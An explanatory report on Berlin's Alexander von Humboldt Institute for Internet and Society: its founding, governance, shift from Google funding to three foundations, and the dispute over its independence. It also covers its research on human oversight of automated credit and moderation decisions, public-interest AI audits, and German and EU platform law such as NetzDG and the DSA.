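# The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) and its work on AI governance

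## How HIIG was founded, is governed and is paid for

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) is a research institute in Berlin that studies how digital technology and society shape each other. Humboldt University, the Berlin University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center founded it in 2011. The Hans-Bredow-Institut, a media research institute in Hamburg, joined as a cooperation partner. HIIG has about thirty employees. Much of its work, including its work on artificial intelligence (AI), concerns governance, which means steering conduct by rules of any kind, from statutes to a company's terms of use. The term "platform" also recurs, and means an online service, such as a social network or a marketplace, where other people post, sell or talk under conditions that the operator sets.

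The institute has two kinds of funding. Institutional funding covers its general running costs, while third-party funding consists of grants that its researchers win from ministries, foundations or the EU for particular projects. For more than a decade, the institutional funding came mainly from Google, whose business falls within HIIG's field of study. People have argued since the institute was founded about whether this compromised its research.

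### The founding

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, announced in February 2011 that the company would support an institute for internet and society in Berlin. The institute opened on 25 October 2011 at Humboldt University, before some 500 guests from politics, business and science. In a blog post for the occasion, Google introduced four founding directors, one from each partner institution. Ingolf Pernice, a constitutional lawyer at Humboldt University, would study constitutional aspects of the internet; Jeanette Hofmann of the WZB, internet policy; Thomas Schildhauer of the University of the Arts, innovation; and Wolfgang Schulz of the Hans-Bredow-Institut, the internet's effect on media. Participants in a symposium over the following three days discussed the first research agenda.

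Google was not popular in Germany at the time. In DW's *Online giant Google funds Internet institute in Berlin* (2011), Heiner Kiesel recalled the resistance to Street View, whose cameras had photographed people's homes, and German authorities' repeated complaints about data protection. Kiesel put the cost of the new institute at about 4.5 million euros.

Sources, including HIIG's own pages, give different founding years. HIIG's *Selbstverpflichtung Initiative Transparente Zivilgesellschaft (ITZ)* (2026), a declaration under a German transparency scheme for non-profit bodies, gives 2012 under "founding year" and 2011 a few lines later. The institute opened in October 2011, but the company behind it entered the commercial register only on 28 March 2012.

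### Who runs it

That company is a non-profit with limited liability (gGmbH) and has belonged to a foundation, the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft, since 2015. HIIG's transparency report for 2024, *Transparenzbericht für das Geschäftsjahr vom 01. Januar bis 31. Dezember 2024*, gives the fullest account of the arrangement.

A seven-member board, the Stifterrat, supervises the foundation. The three Berlin founders send one member each, usually a president or managing director. GFI, the non-profit company through which Google paid its donations, sends another. The other three come from research, politics and society at large, and one of them, Felix Streiter of the Carl Zeiss Foundation, has chaired the board since June 2024. Members are unpaid, and the board met twice in 2024. It appoints the foundation's executive board, according to Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft's *Committees*, and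 advises it on structure and strategy.

The executive board represents the foundation legally and manages its budget. Its two members, Schildhauer and Schulz, are both founding directors of HIIG, which the foundation owns. Karina Preiß is managing director of both the foundation and the institute. Outside oversight of this small group comes mainly from the Stifterrat.

The research directors lead HIIG's research and set its agenda together, while keeping their professorships at partner institutions. In 2024 each full director received an allowance of 2,000 euros a month for this work, and the elected speaker received 500 euros more. A scientific advisory board reviews the agenda. Its nine members in 2024 included Robin Mansell of the London School of Economics and Kim Lane Scheppele of Princeton. Niva Elkin-Koren, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, has chaired it since September 2012.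 HIIG counts the board among the safeguards of its independence, but the board can only advise, and it met once in 2024.

HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute* lists Hofmann as speaker and Preiß as managing director in 2026. HIIG's staff list names Hofmann and Schulz as research directors and the computer scientist Björn Scheuermann of Darmstadt as an associated director. Pernice has retired. Schildhauer is no longer listed among the directors but is still on the foundation's executive board, according to both HIIG and the foundation.

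These people link HIIG to its partners. Hofmann works at the WZB, whose managing director also has a seat on the Stifterrat. Schulz sits on the board of the Hans-Bredow-Institut, now called the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, which has had a cooperation agreement with HIIG since July 2012 and a new one since January 2024. The Weizenbaum Institute, also in Berlin, works in much the same field as HIIG but has no part in this structure. The two differ mainly in funding, as the federal government pays for the Weizenbaum Institute's basic operation, whereas HIIG gets federal money only by winning project grants.

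### From Google to three foundations

In 2011 Google committed 4.5 million euros to cover the years to the end of 2013, or roughly 1.5 million a year once the institute was running. It extended the funding before that period ended. HIIG's *Institute for Internet and Society secures long-term funding* (2013) announced six more years, with 2014 to 2016 guaranteed and 2017 to 2019 optional, but did not give the amount.

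A further 4.5 million euros from GFI followed in May 2019. In the German text of HIIG's *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019), Hofmann called it GFI's concluding grant and said it would keep the research programmes going and allow HIIG to set up an AI & Society Lab. So Google's money helped start the institute's organised work on AI. By then, according to the same release, about half of that year's budget came from other sources.

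Google remained the main funder until 2023. On 15 October 2025 HIIG (2025) announced that three German non-profit foundations, the Joachim Herz Foundation, Stiftung Mercator and the Foundation Science and Democracy, would succeed Google and together give four million euros. The two grants listed in HIIG's *Research Report 2025* run from October 2025 to September 2029. If the third has the same term, the new institutional funding comes to about one million euros a year, a third less than Google paid at the start, before adjusting for inflation.

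HIIG puts its third-party funding at around three million euros a year. On that figure, institutional money makes up about a quarter of its income. The research report suggests somewhat less project money than that. It lists 2.41 million euros in all, and without the first instalments from Mercator and the Foundation Science and Democracy the project grants add up to 2.23 million. (The column bears the heading "Funding 2024", but it includes grants that began in October 2025, so the figures are probably those for 2025.)

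The federal and state governments jointly decided to give HIIG's partner, the Hans-Bredow-Institut, an additional 10.3 million euros between 2026 and 2029 for a single expansion project, and to raise its core budget permanently by 3.3 million euros from 2030 (Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Judith Möller Appointed to the Board of Directors*, 2025). HIIG's entire institutional funding over almost the same four years is less than half of that 10.3 million.

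The first payment from the foundations came 21 months after the end of Google's last year as main funder. How HIIG financed itself during those months has to be inferred from its abridged accounts for 2024 (*Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024*, 2025) and 2025 (*Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2025 bis zum 31.12.2025*, 2026).

| At year end, in euros | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
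|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bank balances | 1,937,955 | 1,262,845 | 956,045 |
| Liabilities | 2,093,419 | 1,429,043 | 286,528 |
| Equity | 35,670 | 35,670 | 878,899 |

HIIG records project money it has received but not yet spent as a liability. In 2024 its cash and liabilities both fell by about 670,000 euros, as one would expect of an institute paying some of its costs from money it already had. Some of that money may have been left over from Google's last gift, but the accounts do not break it down by donor.

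HIIG's equity jumped in 2025, most likely because the institute moved money it had recorded as a liability into its own reserves. Liabilities shrank by 1.14 million euros that year while reserves grew by 0.84 million, and cash fell again. HIIG does not explain the change in its accounts.

HIIG's average number of employees fell by almost a quarter, from 49.75 in 2024 to 38 in 2025. At the end of 2025 the core team had 11 full-time and 20 part-time staff, including student assistants. The 2024 accounts list leases at two addresses in Französische Straße, and the 2025 accounts list only one. HIIG seems to expect to stay there, since the remaining lease carries 1.3 million euros in future rent.

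With the new money came a new research structure. Until 2025 HIIG had three long-term programmes, on the evolving digital society, on data and infrastructure, and on knowledge and society. It now has four research areas:

- Democratic Change and Knowledge, on trust in facts and the role of science in democratic debate;
- AI and Society, on how to design and assess AI systems in the public interest (the 2026 staff list calls this area "Societal Values, Transformation and AI");
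- New Technologies and the Future of Law, on how legal systems and technologies such as AI and quantum computing affect one another;
- Innovation, Entrepreneurship and Society, on what companies owe to society in the digital transformation.

HIIG presented three of these as the focus of the foundations' grant, and AI and Society as an existing strength that complements them. By then, the AI work had come to be funded largely by project grants. The two largest in the 2025 list, at about 358,000 euros each, are ImpactAI, funded by the VolkswagenStiftung, and a Mercator project on human oversight of automated decisions.

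### The dispute over independence

Doubts about Google's motives appeared in the press within days of the opening. In the DW report, Kiesel asked whether the company was interfering in supposedly independent research. Google spokesman Ralf Bremer answered that critical results would be welcome. Kiesel also noted that separate bodies handled the research and the sponsorship. Pernice joked that he was the one exploiting Google, and said that if the company ever disliked the work, he could always go back to European law. Private funding was not unusual at German universities. The Stifterverband, an association that promotes private funding of science, counted more than 600 professors paid by business. But critics had previously accused Deutsche Bank of seeking influence through a finance professorship for which it gave three million euros.

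The most serious accusations came in March 2018, in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Academic Influence in Europe*. The project, then called the Google Transparency Project, belongs to the Campaign for Accountability, an American watchdog group. It argued that Google had built a network of friendly academics across Europe, and gave HIIG as its first example. According to the project, Google had paid at least nine million euros to help set up the institute when German politicians were voicing concern about the company's power. The project said that HIIG had since published more than 240 scholarly papers on internet policy, many of them on issues central to Google's profits. It also said that HIIG ran a journal with Google's money (evidently *Internet Policy Review*) and, through an international network of research centres, extended its reach to India and Brazil, where Google wanted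 to grow. The project further accused Google's policy executives of steering the research priorities of the institutes that the company had helped to create in Germany, France and Britain.

The sum is plausible. Google gave 4.5 million euros in 2011 and then funded the institute for at least three more years at an undisclosed rate. If the project's figure is right, the 2019 gift brought the total to at least 13.5 million euros.

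The number of papers is much weaker evidence. An institute for internet research will publish on copyright, privacy and platform regulation whoever funds it, and all of these matter to Google. Conclusions that favoured Google would be stronger evidence, but the project cited no HIIG paper that argued in the company's favour, only amounts, topics and affiliations. It did offer such evidence against the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels, citing a researcher who had opened a talk in the European Parliament by asking "What Internet monopolies?" and soon afterwards published a paper attacking the arguments of Google's critics.

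The charge that Google steered the institute has slightly more support. Max Senges of Google's policy team in Germany wrote the blog post announcing the opening. He said that the goal was "hands on" research rather than just analysis and reflection, and that the institute would draw on insights from technology companies like Google. The academics were only beginning to discuss their agenda that week. Senges also promised that Google would not interfere with the research, but Google could keep that promise and still have helped decide what kind of institute HIIG would be.

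Vanian (2017), in *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers*, reported Google's reply to an earlier study of American academics by the Campaign for Accountability. Google called the study "highly misleading" and complained that the group would not name its corporate backers. One known backer was the software company Oracle, a rival of Google's, which denied any part in the study. The complaint is fair, because the group campaigns for transparency, but it has no bearing on whether Google paid HIIG nine million euros or what Google got in return.

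HIIG relies on rules to limit its funders' influence. HIIG's *Financing* says that private donations have been "non-earmarked", meaning that the donor does not tie them to a particular use. The fundraising guidelines that HIIG attaches to every funding agreement bar funders from influencing research or the choice of staff. Under these guidelines, HIIG publishes all results and decides where, and funders get no right to exploit them. These terms are sensible, but the guidelines are undated, so they do not show what Google agreed to in 2011. "Non-earmarked" also needs some qualification today, because Mercator's institutional grant comes "with a focus on" Democratic Change and Knowledge, one of HIIG's four research areas.

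HIIG's account of its funders is in places inexact in ways that flatter the institute. Its financing page lists Google under "initial funding", although Google was the main funder for about twelve years. In its 2026 transparency declaration, HIIG stated that no "person" had supplied more than 10 percent of its budget in 2025. That is true if the word covers only private individuals, but Stiftung Mercator's three grants in the 2025 list add up to about 783,000 euros, close to a third of the total. HIIG does not hide this, since the declaration refers readers to the page with the figures. The institute still depends on one large donor, though less heavily than it depended on Google.

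Google also still has its seat on the Stifterrat. Sabine Frank, who directs government affairs and public policy for Google in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, held it in 2024. Eveline Metzen, with the same job title, held it earlier, as Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft's *Our boards* shows. The foundation's current list still includes Frank, along with new representatives of the WZB and the University of the Arts who joined after the 2024 report. HIIG's page on its structure, which already mentions the three new foundations, still lists a seat for GFI. None of those three has a representative on the foundation's list.

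Members of the Stifterrat are not bound by instructions and must decide by their own conscience. This rule offers little protection in the case of Frank, who as Google's chief lobbyist in the region would hardly need instructions to know the company's interests. But Frank holds only one of seven seats, and the Stifterrat appoints the foundation's executive board and does not handle research. Any influence Google has there would be over appointments and long-term strategy, so reading HIIG's papers would not reveal it.

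Showing that Google influenced HIIG's findings would take different evidence, such as a draft that changed after Google had seen it, a study that was never published, or a former employee's account of being warned off a subject. Correspondence with HIIG's directors could also be telling if it resembled the emails the Wall Street Journal obtained in the American case. In one of those, a law professor asked Google for $5,000, "like last time", for work on a conference. Neither the Tech Transparency Project nor the DW report produced any such evidence about HIIG.

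The absence of such evidence does not fully clear HIIG, because a funder's money is most likely to affect which questions researchers choose, and a study that nobody proposed leaves no correspondence. One could look for that effect by comparing HIIG's publications on competition law, advertising and data protection with those of the Hans-Bredow-Institut, which shares a director with HIIG and is publicly funded, or by comparing HIIG's own output before and after 2023. Neither side in the dispute has offered such a comparison.

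## Research on human oversight and AI in the public interest

The AI & Society Lab, which Google's 2019 grant helped start, studies how to design, use and regulate AI systems so that they respect human rights and democratic principles. HIIG now calls it an "engagement lab", a unit that turns a research area's findings into something people outside research can use.

Two projects make up most of HIIG's recent work in this area. "Human in the Loop?" studies when having a person check a machine's decision makes a real difference. Impact AI examines whether AI projects deliver their promised public benefits.

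### The question of the human in the loop

Lawmakers often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring that a person take part. In 2024 the project's researchers wrote in HIIG's *AI under supervision* that the person's effect was unsettled and varied from case to case. The person may lack the time, knowledge or authority to disagree with the machine, and may still be blamed when something goes wrong.

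Stiftung Mercator is funding HIIG's project *Human in the Loop?* from October 2023 to September 2027. HIIG plans to conduct four case studies, develop a taxonomy of the factors that influence human decisions, and advise on applying laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act.

In each case the researchers draw a model of the whole decision that shows which people and machines take part, what data they use, and who passes what to whom. They adapted this technique from computer science. They then search the model for economic, social, technical, legal and other influences on the people in it. For the credit case they started from published literature and held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions, correcting the model as they learned more. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of Schufa,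 Germany's main credit agency, and of BaFin, the financial regulator.

HIIG finished the credit and content moderation cases in 2025 and began a study of how pilots keep control in automated cockpits. It planned to issue recommendations on aviation from March 2026, but the project's publication list includes nothing on aviation yet. The project page does not describe a fourth case. In 2026, Maurice Stenzel, a researcher on the project, published an article on what health care could learn from the findings so far, though HIIG does not present health care as one of the four cases.

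### How a bank decides on a loan

The credit case is the best documented. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) traces how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers presented the study at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The lead author, Theresa Züger, heads HIIG's research area on AI.

A customer applies online or at a branch, and the bank's software combines the bank's own rating with a score from a credit agency, usually Schufa. The rating draws on income, spending and account history, and the score reflects such things as missed payments, current loans and the number of credit cards. According to the interviewees, the software uses no machine learning. It applies rules that management has set and IT staff have programmed.

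The front-desk advisor sees the result as a traffic light. Green means the advisor should normally approve the loan, and red means the advisor should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the advisor turns to a risk analyst. The analyst considers further criteria and decides largely independently of the software.

Staff can also depart from the recommendation or bypass the software. One advisor described a couple, one of whom had accepted severance pay ten months before drawing a pension. The money easily covered the gap, but the software classed that person as having no income. Another interviewee recalled that an employee had manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave because the system could not.

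The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues had earlier listed nine roles that a human in the loop can play, from correcting errors to serving as a "warm body". Züger and colleagues add a tenth, handling special cases. They also want to widen the "resilience" role, in which a person takes over when a machine fails. At the banks, people take over on yellow, when the machine is working properly but its result is uncertain.

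Whether a check is real depends on more than the right to overrule the software. Apart from general economic and legal conditions, the researchers found fourteen factors that affect the quality of decisions, seven to do with the staff and seven with the technology. Several of them bear directly on whether an employee can disagree with the machine:

- An analyst who assesses the application afresh has more influence than one who starts from the recommendation.
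- Employees need to know what the software can do. Some at the banks took the rule-based system for AI, and even experts overestimated it.
- Bonuses matter. An employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the volume of loans.
- Employees who fear serious consequences for a single mistake may be less willing to deviate from the recommendation.
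- The application form limits what anyone can take into account. If it has no field for an unusual circumstance, the software never learns of it.

The last point matters more as banks move lending online. Front-desk advisors now help customers enter their data correctly. Without them, the only human in the loop is the applicant, who knows the least about how the system works.

A real human check can also make the decision worse. One advisor complained that colleagues had turned down a sound business customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. A financial researcher had heard a lender say it would reject an application that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. Customers judged this way might prefer to have the software decide.

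Züger and colleagues recommend that banks explain the whole decision process to both their staff and applicants. They also recommend that machines pass uncertain cases to people, as they already do with cases marked yellow, and that staff be able to take unusual cases out of the automated process.

### How far the finding goes

In its research report for 2025, HIIG drew the broader conclusion from the project that how well oversight works depends less on technical features than on institutional accountability and how much room people have to intervene.

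The credit study supports only part of this. It gives good reasons to think accountability and room to intervene matter, but it does not rank them above the technical factors. Some of its best examples, such as the missing form fields and the yellow light, are technical.

The researchers also relied on what people told them, and did not measure how often staff overruled the software or whether customers repaid the loans that staff had approved against its advice. More than half of the interviewees worked for lenders, and many of them took pride in human expertise. Züger and colleagues acknowledge that some findings are tentative, and leave a comparison of full automation with partial human oversight to later research. Two completed cases, one limited to German lending, can show how oversight fails and what might repair it, but not which cause matters most in general. A bank could test part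 of the claim by using its own records to compare default rates on loans where staff followed the software's recommendation and loans where they did not.

### A code for content moderation

On social networks, software sorts posts and flags suspicious ones, and human moderators often make the final decision. HIIG discussed this arrangement with experts in three meetings between April and June 2025, and then published a code of conduct, mainly for platform operators.

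HIIG's *Strengthening Trust* contains ten principles that emphasize accountability, due process, fairness and transparency. Under the code, operators should make their partly automated systems lawful and transparent, and protect the fundamental rights of everyone involved, especially their autonomy and safety. According to *New Code of Conduct for Human-Machine Decision-Making Processes in Content Moderation*, an announcement by HIIG's Hamburg partner Leibniz-HBI, operators should also accept independent control and evaluation. Each guideline comes with verifiable proposals for putting it into practice. The code complements the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but is not legally binding.

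One aim of the code is for moderators to come to trust their automated tools. This calls for caution, because bank employees in the credit study sometimes overestimated theirs. Moderators' trust in a tool could improve decisions only if they knew where it fails.

### Oversight in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. This gave companies a reason to add a person to the process, whether or not that person could change anything. The European Court of Justice's Schufa ruling made it harder to avoid the restriction this way, holding that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues conclude that a process in which someone merely accepts the machine's recommendation still legally counts as automated.

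The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness. Providers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

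The HIIG researchers' main complaint is that regulators picture one person reviewing one decision. In the credit study, they note that the Commission defined a human in the loop as someone who intervenes in every decision cycle, then said this was neither possible nor desirable. They propose counting everyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions, from a system's development to its later revision. They also object to making people liable for decisions they have no means to influence.

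This criticism applies more to the GDPR than to the AI Act, which at least requires that overseers have competence and authority. But a law can hardly prescribe how a bank treats an employee who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong. The AI Act may not cover the bank software in HIIG's study, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only execute rules written by people.

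### What makes AI serve the public interest

Züger and Hadi Asghari, a fellow of HIIG, set out criteria for public interest AI in their paper "AI for the public". They drew on political theories in which the public interest is something that people work out through fair procedures, case by case. A good purpose is therefore not enough. Züger, State and Winter (2026), in *Impact Matters!*, list five criteria:

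- public justification, an openly stated argument for why the project uses AI, how this serves the public and why it is better than the alternatives;
- equity, in the design of the system as well as in its purpose;
- deliberation and participation, so that the people affected can influence the design and governance of the project;
- technical safeguards for data quality, accuracy, privacy and security;
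- openness to validation by third parties.

They can be applied, for example, to Full Fact AI, which a British fact-checking organisation developed for its own staff and for fact checkers elsewhere. The software monitors the media, picks out claims and scores each by how much it deserves checking. According to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers*, users see the highest-scoring claims each morning, sorted by topic. In one case the tool drew attention to a misreported study of prostate cancer screening. A fact checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report, and a newspaper then issued a correction too.

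Full Fact does well on public justification because it says openly what the software is for and argues that no human team could follow so many sources. It also submitted to an outside assessment by HIIG, which counts towards openness to validation.

Participation is more doubtful. Full Fact invites organisations that want to use or test the software to get in touch, but the system also affects the politicians whose claims it selects and the public that reads the results. Judging equity and accuracy would require data on the claims that the software scores too low, including whether it underrates claims about subjects that matter mostly to minorities.

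Human oversight is also a question here, because people decide whether a claim is true but the software influences which claims they look at. A fact checker can easily discard a bad suggestion but may never see a claim that the software ranked too low. Full Fact also uses conventional media monitoring alongside the tool, which offers some protection against this.

### Impact AI

The five criteria describe what to look for, but they don't include a method for assessing it. The Impact AI project is meant to supply one. The VolkswagenStiftung is funding the project, which runs from January 2025 to December 2029. HIIG works on it with Greenpeace Germany and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that audits companies for their contribution to society. They plan to examine 15 AI projects already in use.

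The method combines the public interest with environmental, social and economic sustainability, and gives priority to the environment. Before an audit, the researchers study public sources, request internal documents and consult independent experts in the field. They then conduct at least four interviews, two with an organisational lead of the project and two with a technical lead. The interviews cover 218 questions on topics including funding, complaints procedures, training data, energy use and what the developers would do differently if they built the system again.

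Finally, the researchers rate the project against a set of criteria on a five-point scale from green to red. The number of criteria is 32 in the January 2026 manuscript, 25 on HIIG's current project page, *Impact AI*, and 26 in a job advertisement HIIG published in September 2026. The advertised role involves refining the method so that other organisations can use it themselves.

HIIG had intended to present the method at FAccT in 2026, but the project's publication list includes no FAccT paper. It lists an HIIG discussion paper on the method and a paper from GoodIT, a conference on technology for social good, on templates for documenting the sustainability of AI systems.

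The first three cases concern democracy. Züger told Döbereiner in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* (2026) that the team had audited two projects by established non-governmental organisations, one against disinformation and one on the formation of political opinion. A case on digital administration was to follow. HIIG has published an assessment report on Full Fact AI, with strengths, possible improvements and recommendations. HIIG has drawn no general conclusion about AI and democracy, and its *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (July 2026) still reported little empirical evidence either way.

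The team will have to speed up to audit 15 projects by the end of 2029. Even if it completes all three cases by the end of 2026, it must then audit four projects a year, and HIIG's own target is about three a year.

The audits rely heavily on what project owners say about their own work. The owners have an interest in a green rating, and all four core interviews are with members of their team. Züger and colleagues partly address this by also using documents and independent experts. They interview users or people affected by the system only where they consider it necessary, and they plan to run experiments on the models and data if the owners grant access. Documents can expose a false statement about training data or funding, but they are less useful for finding out whether a system has improved public debate. To find that out, every audit would have to include interviews with the people affected.

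Owners must agree to an audit, and HIIG now invites them to apply for one. Projects with something to hide are unlikely to apply, so the 15 results will probably look better than the field as a whole.

Other critics object to the language of "AI for Good". Deshmukh and Samdub (2026), in *Beyond Impact Lingo*, published by the AI Now Institute, argue that the industry uses such terms to justify environmental exploitation, mass exclusion and "modern imperialism". Züger shares many of these concerns, and in the interview with Döbereiner pointed to the energy and water that generative AI consumes and to the poorly paid workers who label its data. Because Impact AI assesses projects one at a time, it can test whether a particular project deserves the label, but not whether the label does more harm than good by improving the industry's image.

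### Work, administration and the limits of the agenda

HIIG also studies how people use AI at work. In 2025 its researchers interviewed 27 people in marketing and human resources about generative AI. They used it to search for information, collect ideas, and draft and polish texts, and felt that it saved them time and money. They saw mixed effects on quality, since the tools gave them more ideas but also made their results more alike. These are users' impressions, and HIIG has since begun case studies in German organisations to see how whole companies adopt the technology. Its entrepreneurship researchers study more broadly how new ventures can address social problems. For the public sector, HIIG developed an air quality dashboard for Berlin with city administrations and companies, and turned the lessons into a handbook on data governance. In nursing, it helped to create synthetic patient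 data that developers can use without exposing real patients, and a tool for AI projects to assess whether they are ready to start.

HIIG researchers produced an open-access book with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology on how autonomous weapons are actually used and how they are imagined in politics and science fiction.

HIIG's *Our Research* (2012, last revised in May 2026) does not list the risks of the most capable AI models, such as loss of human control, among the institute's four research areas and two labs. The closest area is the future of law, which covers who should set the rules for new technologies, and when. The omission may be partly deliberate. A post on HIIG's blog rejects the image of AI as a "killing machine" that will one day surpass its creators, and treats AI as a matter of human responsibility.

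HIIG's findings on oversight may not carry over to such models either. The bank's software can show a yellow light because people decided in advance which cases count as unclear. A more capable model may be wrong without indicating any uncertainty, so nothing prompts a person to step in.

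## Research on the rules of online platforms

HIIG's legal researchers study who may set the rules for speech online and how the public can hold them to account. Much of their research overlaps with that of the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI), where Wolfgang Schulz is also a director. Schulz and Matthias Kettemann, who heads HIIG's research area on law, have also published and advised in their own names, so HIIG can claim only part of the credit for several of the results below.

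### A constitution for the internet

Ingolf Pernice, one of HIIG's founding directors, led a research group on global constitutionalism and the internet. *Researching Global Constitutionalism and the Internet at HIIG* (Pohle, Schwarz and Höppner, 2020) reports that the group studied how technologies help form norms beyond the state, in fields from surveillance to digital identity.

*Global Constitutionalism and the Internet* (Pernice, 2015) started from the fact that one country's policies affect people elsewhere who had no vote on them. Migration, climate change and organised crime also call for common rules, but existing international bodies do not produce rules that are both effective and legitimate. Pernice argued that the internet makes a remedy possible, because citizens can use it to inform themselves, debate and exercise control across borders. Global rules could then bind people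 legitimately if they came from a seven-stage process that gave those people a voice and included later revision. This argument builds on a view Pernice had developed for the European Union, that citizens create a constitution to establish and limit power, and that a constitution does not need a state.

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, raises a serious objection. He holds that a constitution needs a people who can adopt it and a public authority that it can bind, and that neither exists globally. The internet lets more people take part in a debate, but it does not give them equal weight, and no global court can strike down a platform's rules.

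Kettemann admired this work and, in *Taking Ingolf Pernice Seriously* (2020), praised Pernice for putting people first in an age of powerful companies. Kettemann's own theory, set out in the book *The Normative Order of the Internet* (2020), grew out of research in Frankfurt rather than at HIIG. He argues that treaties, national laws, technical standards and companies' terms of use already form an order on the internet. He considers a norm a legitimate part of this order if it is coherent in itself, compatible with the other norms and consistent with the order's purpose, whether a state or a company wrote it.

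Nobody is responsible for applying the test, so a platform can keep using terms that a scholar finds illegitimate. Calling the whole collection an "order" may even give private rules more respect than they deserve.

In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook could ban more speech than the law does, but had to inform users about removals and give them a chance to respond. It struck down Facebook's terms because they did not guarantee this. The court held a private rule to constitutional standards, much as Pernice and Kettemann would want, but it was a national court applying German contract law, which is closer to Grimm's theory.

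### NetzDG and the fear of excessive removal

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) aimed to make social networks remove content that was already criminal, such as incitement to hatred. It covered networks with more than two million registered users in Germany. They had to remove "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a user's complaint and other unlawful content generally within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to 50 million euros.

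Schulz criticised the law in a HIIG discussion paper in 2018. Networks could be fined for leaving unlawful posts up but not for deleting lawful ones, so moderators had reason to delete when in doubt. Short deadlines made this worse, because whether a remark is a criminal insult often depends on its context. Schulz also saw a conflict with the EU's country-of-origin principle, under which an online service is regulated mainly by the member state where it is based, which for most large networks is Ireland.

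This conclusion suited Google, which owned YouTube and was HIIG's main funder at the time. But Reporters Without Borders and the UN's special rapporteur on free expression had raised similar concerns.

The networks' own figures show little sign of excessive removal. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed about 27 percent of the roughly 215,000 items that users reported under the law. Twitter acted on about 11 percent of some 265,000 complaints. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported items and removed 362. The government's 2020 evaluation found no firm evidence of excessive removal either.

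However, a removal rate does not show how many of the deleted posts were lawful. Networks also checked complaints against their own rules first, so many removals never appeared in the NetzDG figures. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros for under-reporting complaints. In 2024 the Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in Germany, France and Sweden and judged at least 87 percent of them lawful. But platforms delete lawful comments under their own rules, and page owners and commenters delete comments too, so the study cannot show whether NetzDG caused these deletions. Schulz was right about the incentive, but its effect remains unproven.

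An amendment in 2021 partly addressed the criticism by requiring networks to review a removal if the user asked. In November 2023 the European Court of Justice supported the country-of-origin argument in a case about a similar Austrian law, ruling that a member state may not impose general duties of this kind on services based elsewhere in the EU.

### The Media State Treaty

Germany's sixteen states brought the Media State Treaty into force in November 2020. Unlike NetzDG, which dealt with what platforms remove, the treaty also deals with what they show. It covers "media intermediaries" that average at least a million users a month in Germany. These are services, such as search engines and social networks, that select and present other people's journalism.

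An intermediary must explain in plain language the main criteria by which it selects and ranks content, how it weighs them, and how its algorithms work. If it has particularly strong influence over whether people see journalistic content, it also must not discriminate. It discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if those criteria systematically and unfairly hinder certain providers.

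Schulz contributed to the groundwork for these rules through HBI. In 2014, he and the lawyer Winfried Kluth wrote an expert report for the states' broadcasting commission on how media law should respond to the merging of broadcasting and online services. HBI's page on the *DSA Research Network* also lists an expert opinion by Schulz, Kettemann and three colleagues on the states' current plans to reform the treaty. This work belongs more to HBI's record than to HIIG's, and none of it shows that the states took any particular clause from Schulz.

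The ban on discrimination is hard to enforce. Normally only the affected media company can complain, and it must show a systematic pattern in a ranking whose inner workings it cannot see. An intermediary whose published criteria reward popularity can also favour large outlets while applying those criteria consistently, which leaves a small publisher to argue that the criteria themselves are unfair. The European Commission raised doubts about the treaty's compatibility with the country-of-origin principle before it took effect, and the 2023 judgment strengthened those doubts.

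### Standards of the Council of Europe

Schulz chaired the Council of Europe's committee of experts on internet intermediaries in 2016 and 2017. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the committee's text in March 2018 as a recommendation to its member states. He did this work as an individual expert, though it drew on the same research interests as the work at HIIG and HBI.

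Under the recommendation, states should base any demand for removal on law and should not oblige intermediaries to monitor all content. Companies should explain their rules, offer users an effective remedy and provide human review of automated decisions where appropriate. The recommendation also warns that disproportionate penalties will lead companies to restrict lawful speech, which was Schulz's complaint about NetzDG.

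The same committee prepared a study on algorithms and human rights, with the researcher Ben Wagner as rapporteur. It covered the effects of automated decisions on privacy, fair trials and discrimination, as well as on speech. Neither the study nor the recommendation is binding. Several of the recommendation's requirements, including reasons for removals and a way to appeal, later became binding in the EU through the Digital Services Act, but lawmakers had many other sources for them.

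### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content promptly and carefully, give reasons for their decisions and let users contest them, but it sets no fixed deadlines like those in NetzDG. Because the DSA harmonises these rules across the EU, it displaced national laws on the same matters. In May 2024 Germany repealed most of NetzDG, leaving little more than a duty to name someone in the country who can receive legal documents. The DSA still limits national law. In the DSA Research Network's *Recap of the 4th meeting* (2026), participants reported that experts in Germany see limited scope for national legislation on youth protection online.

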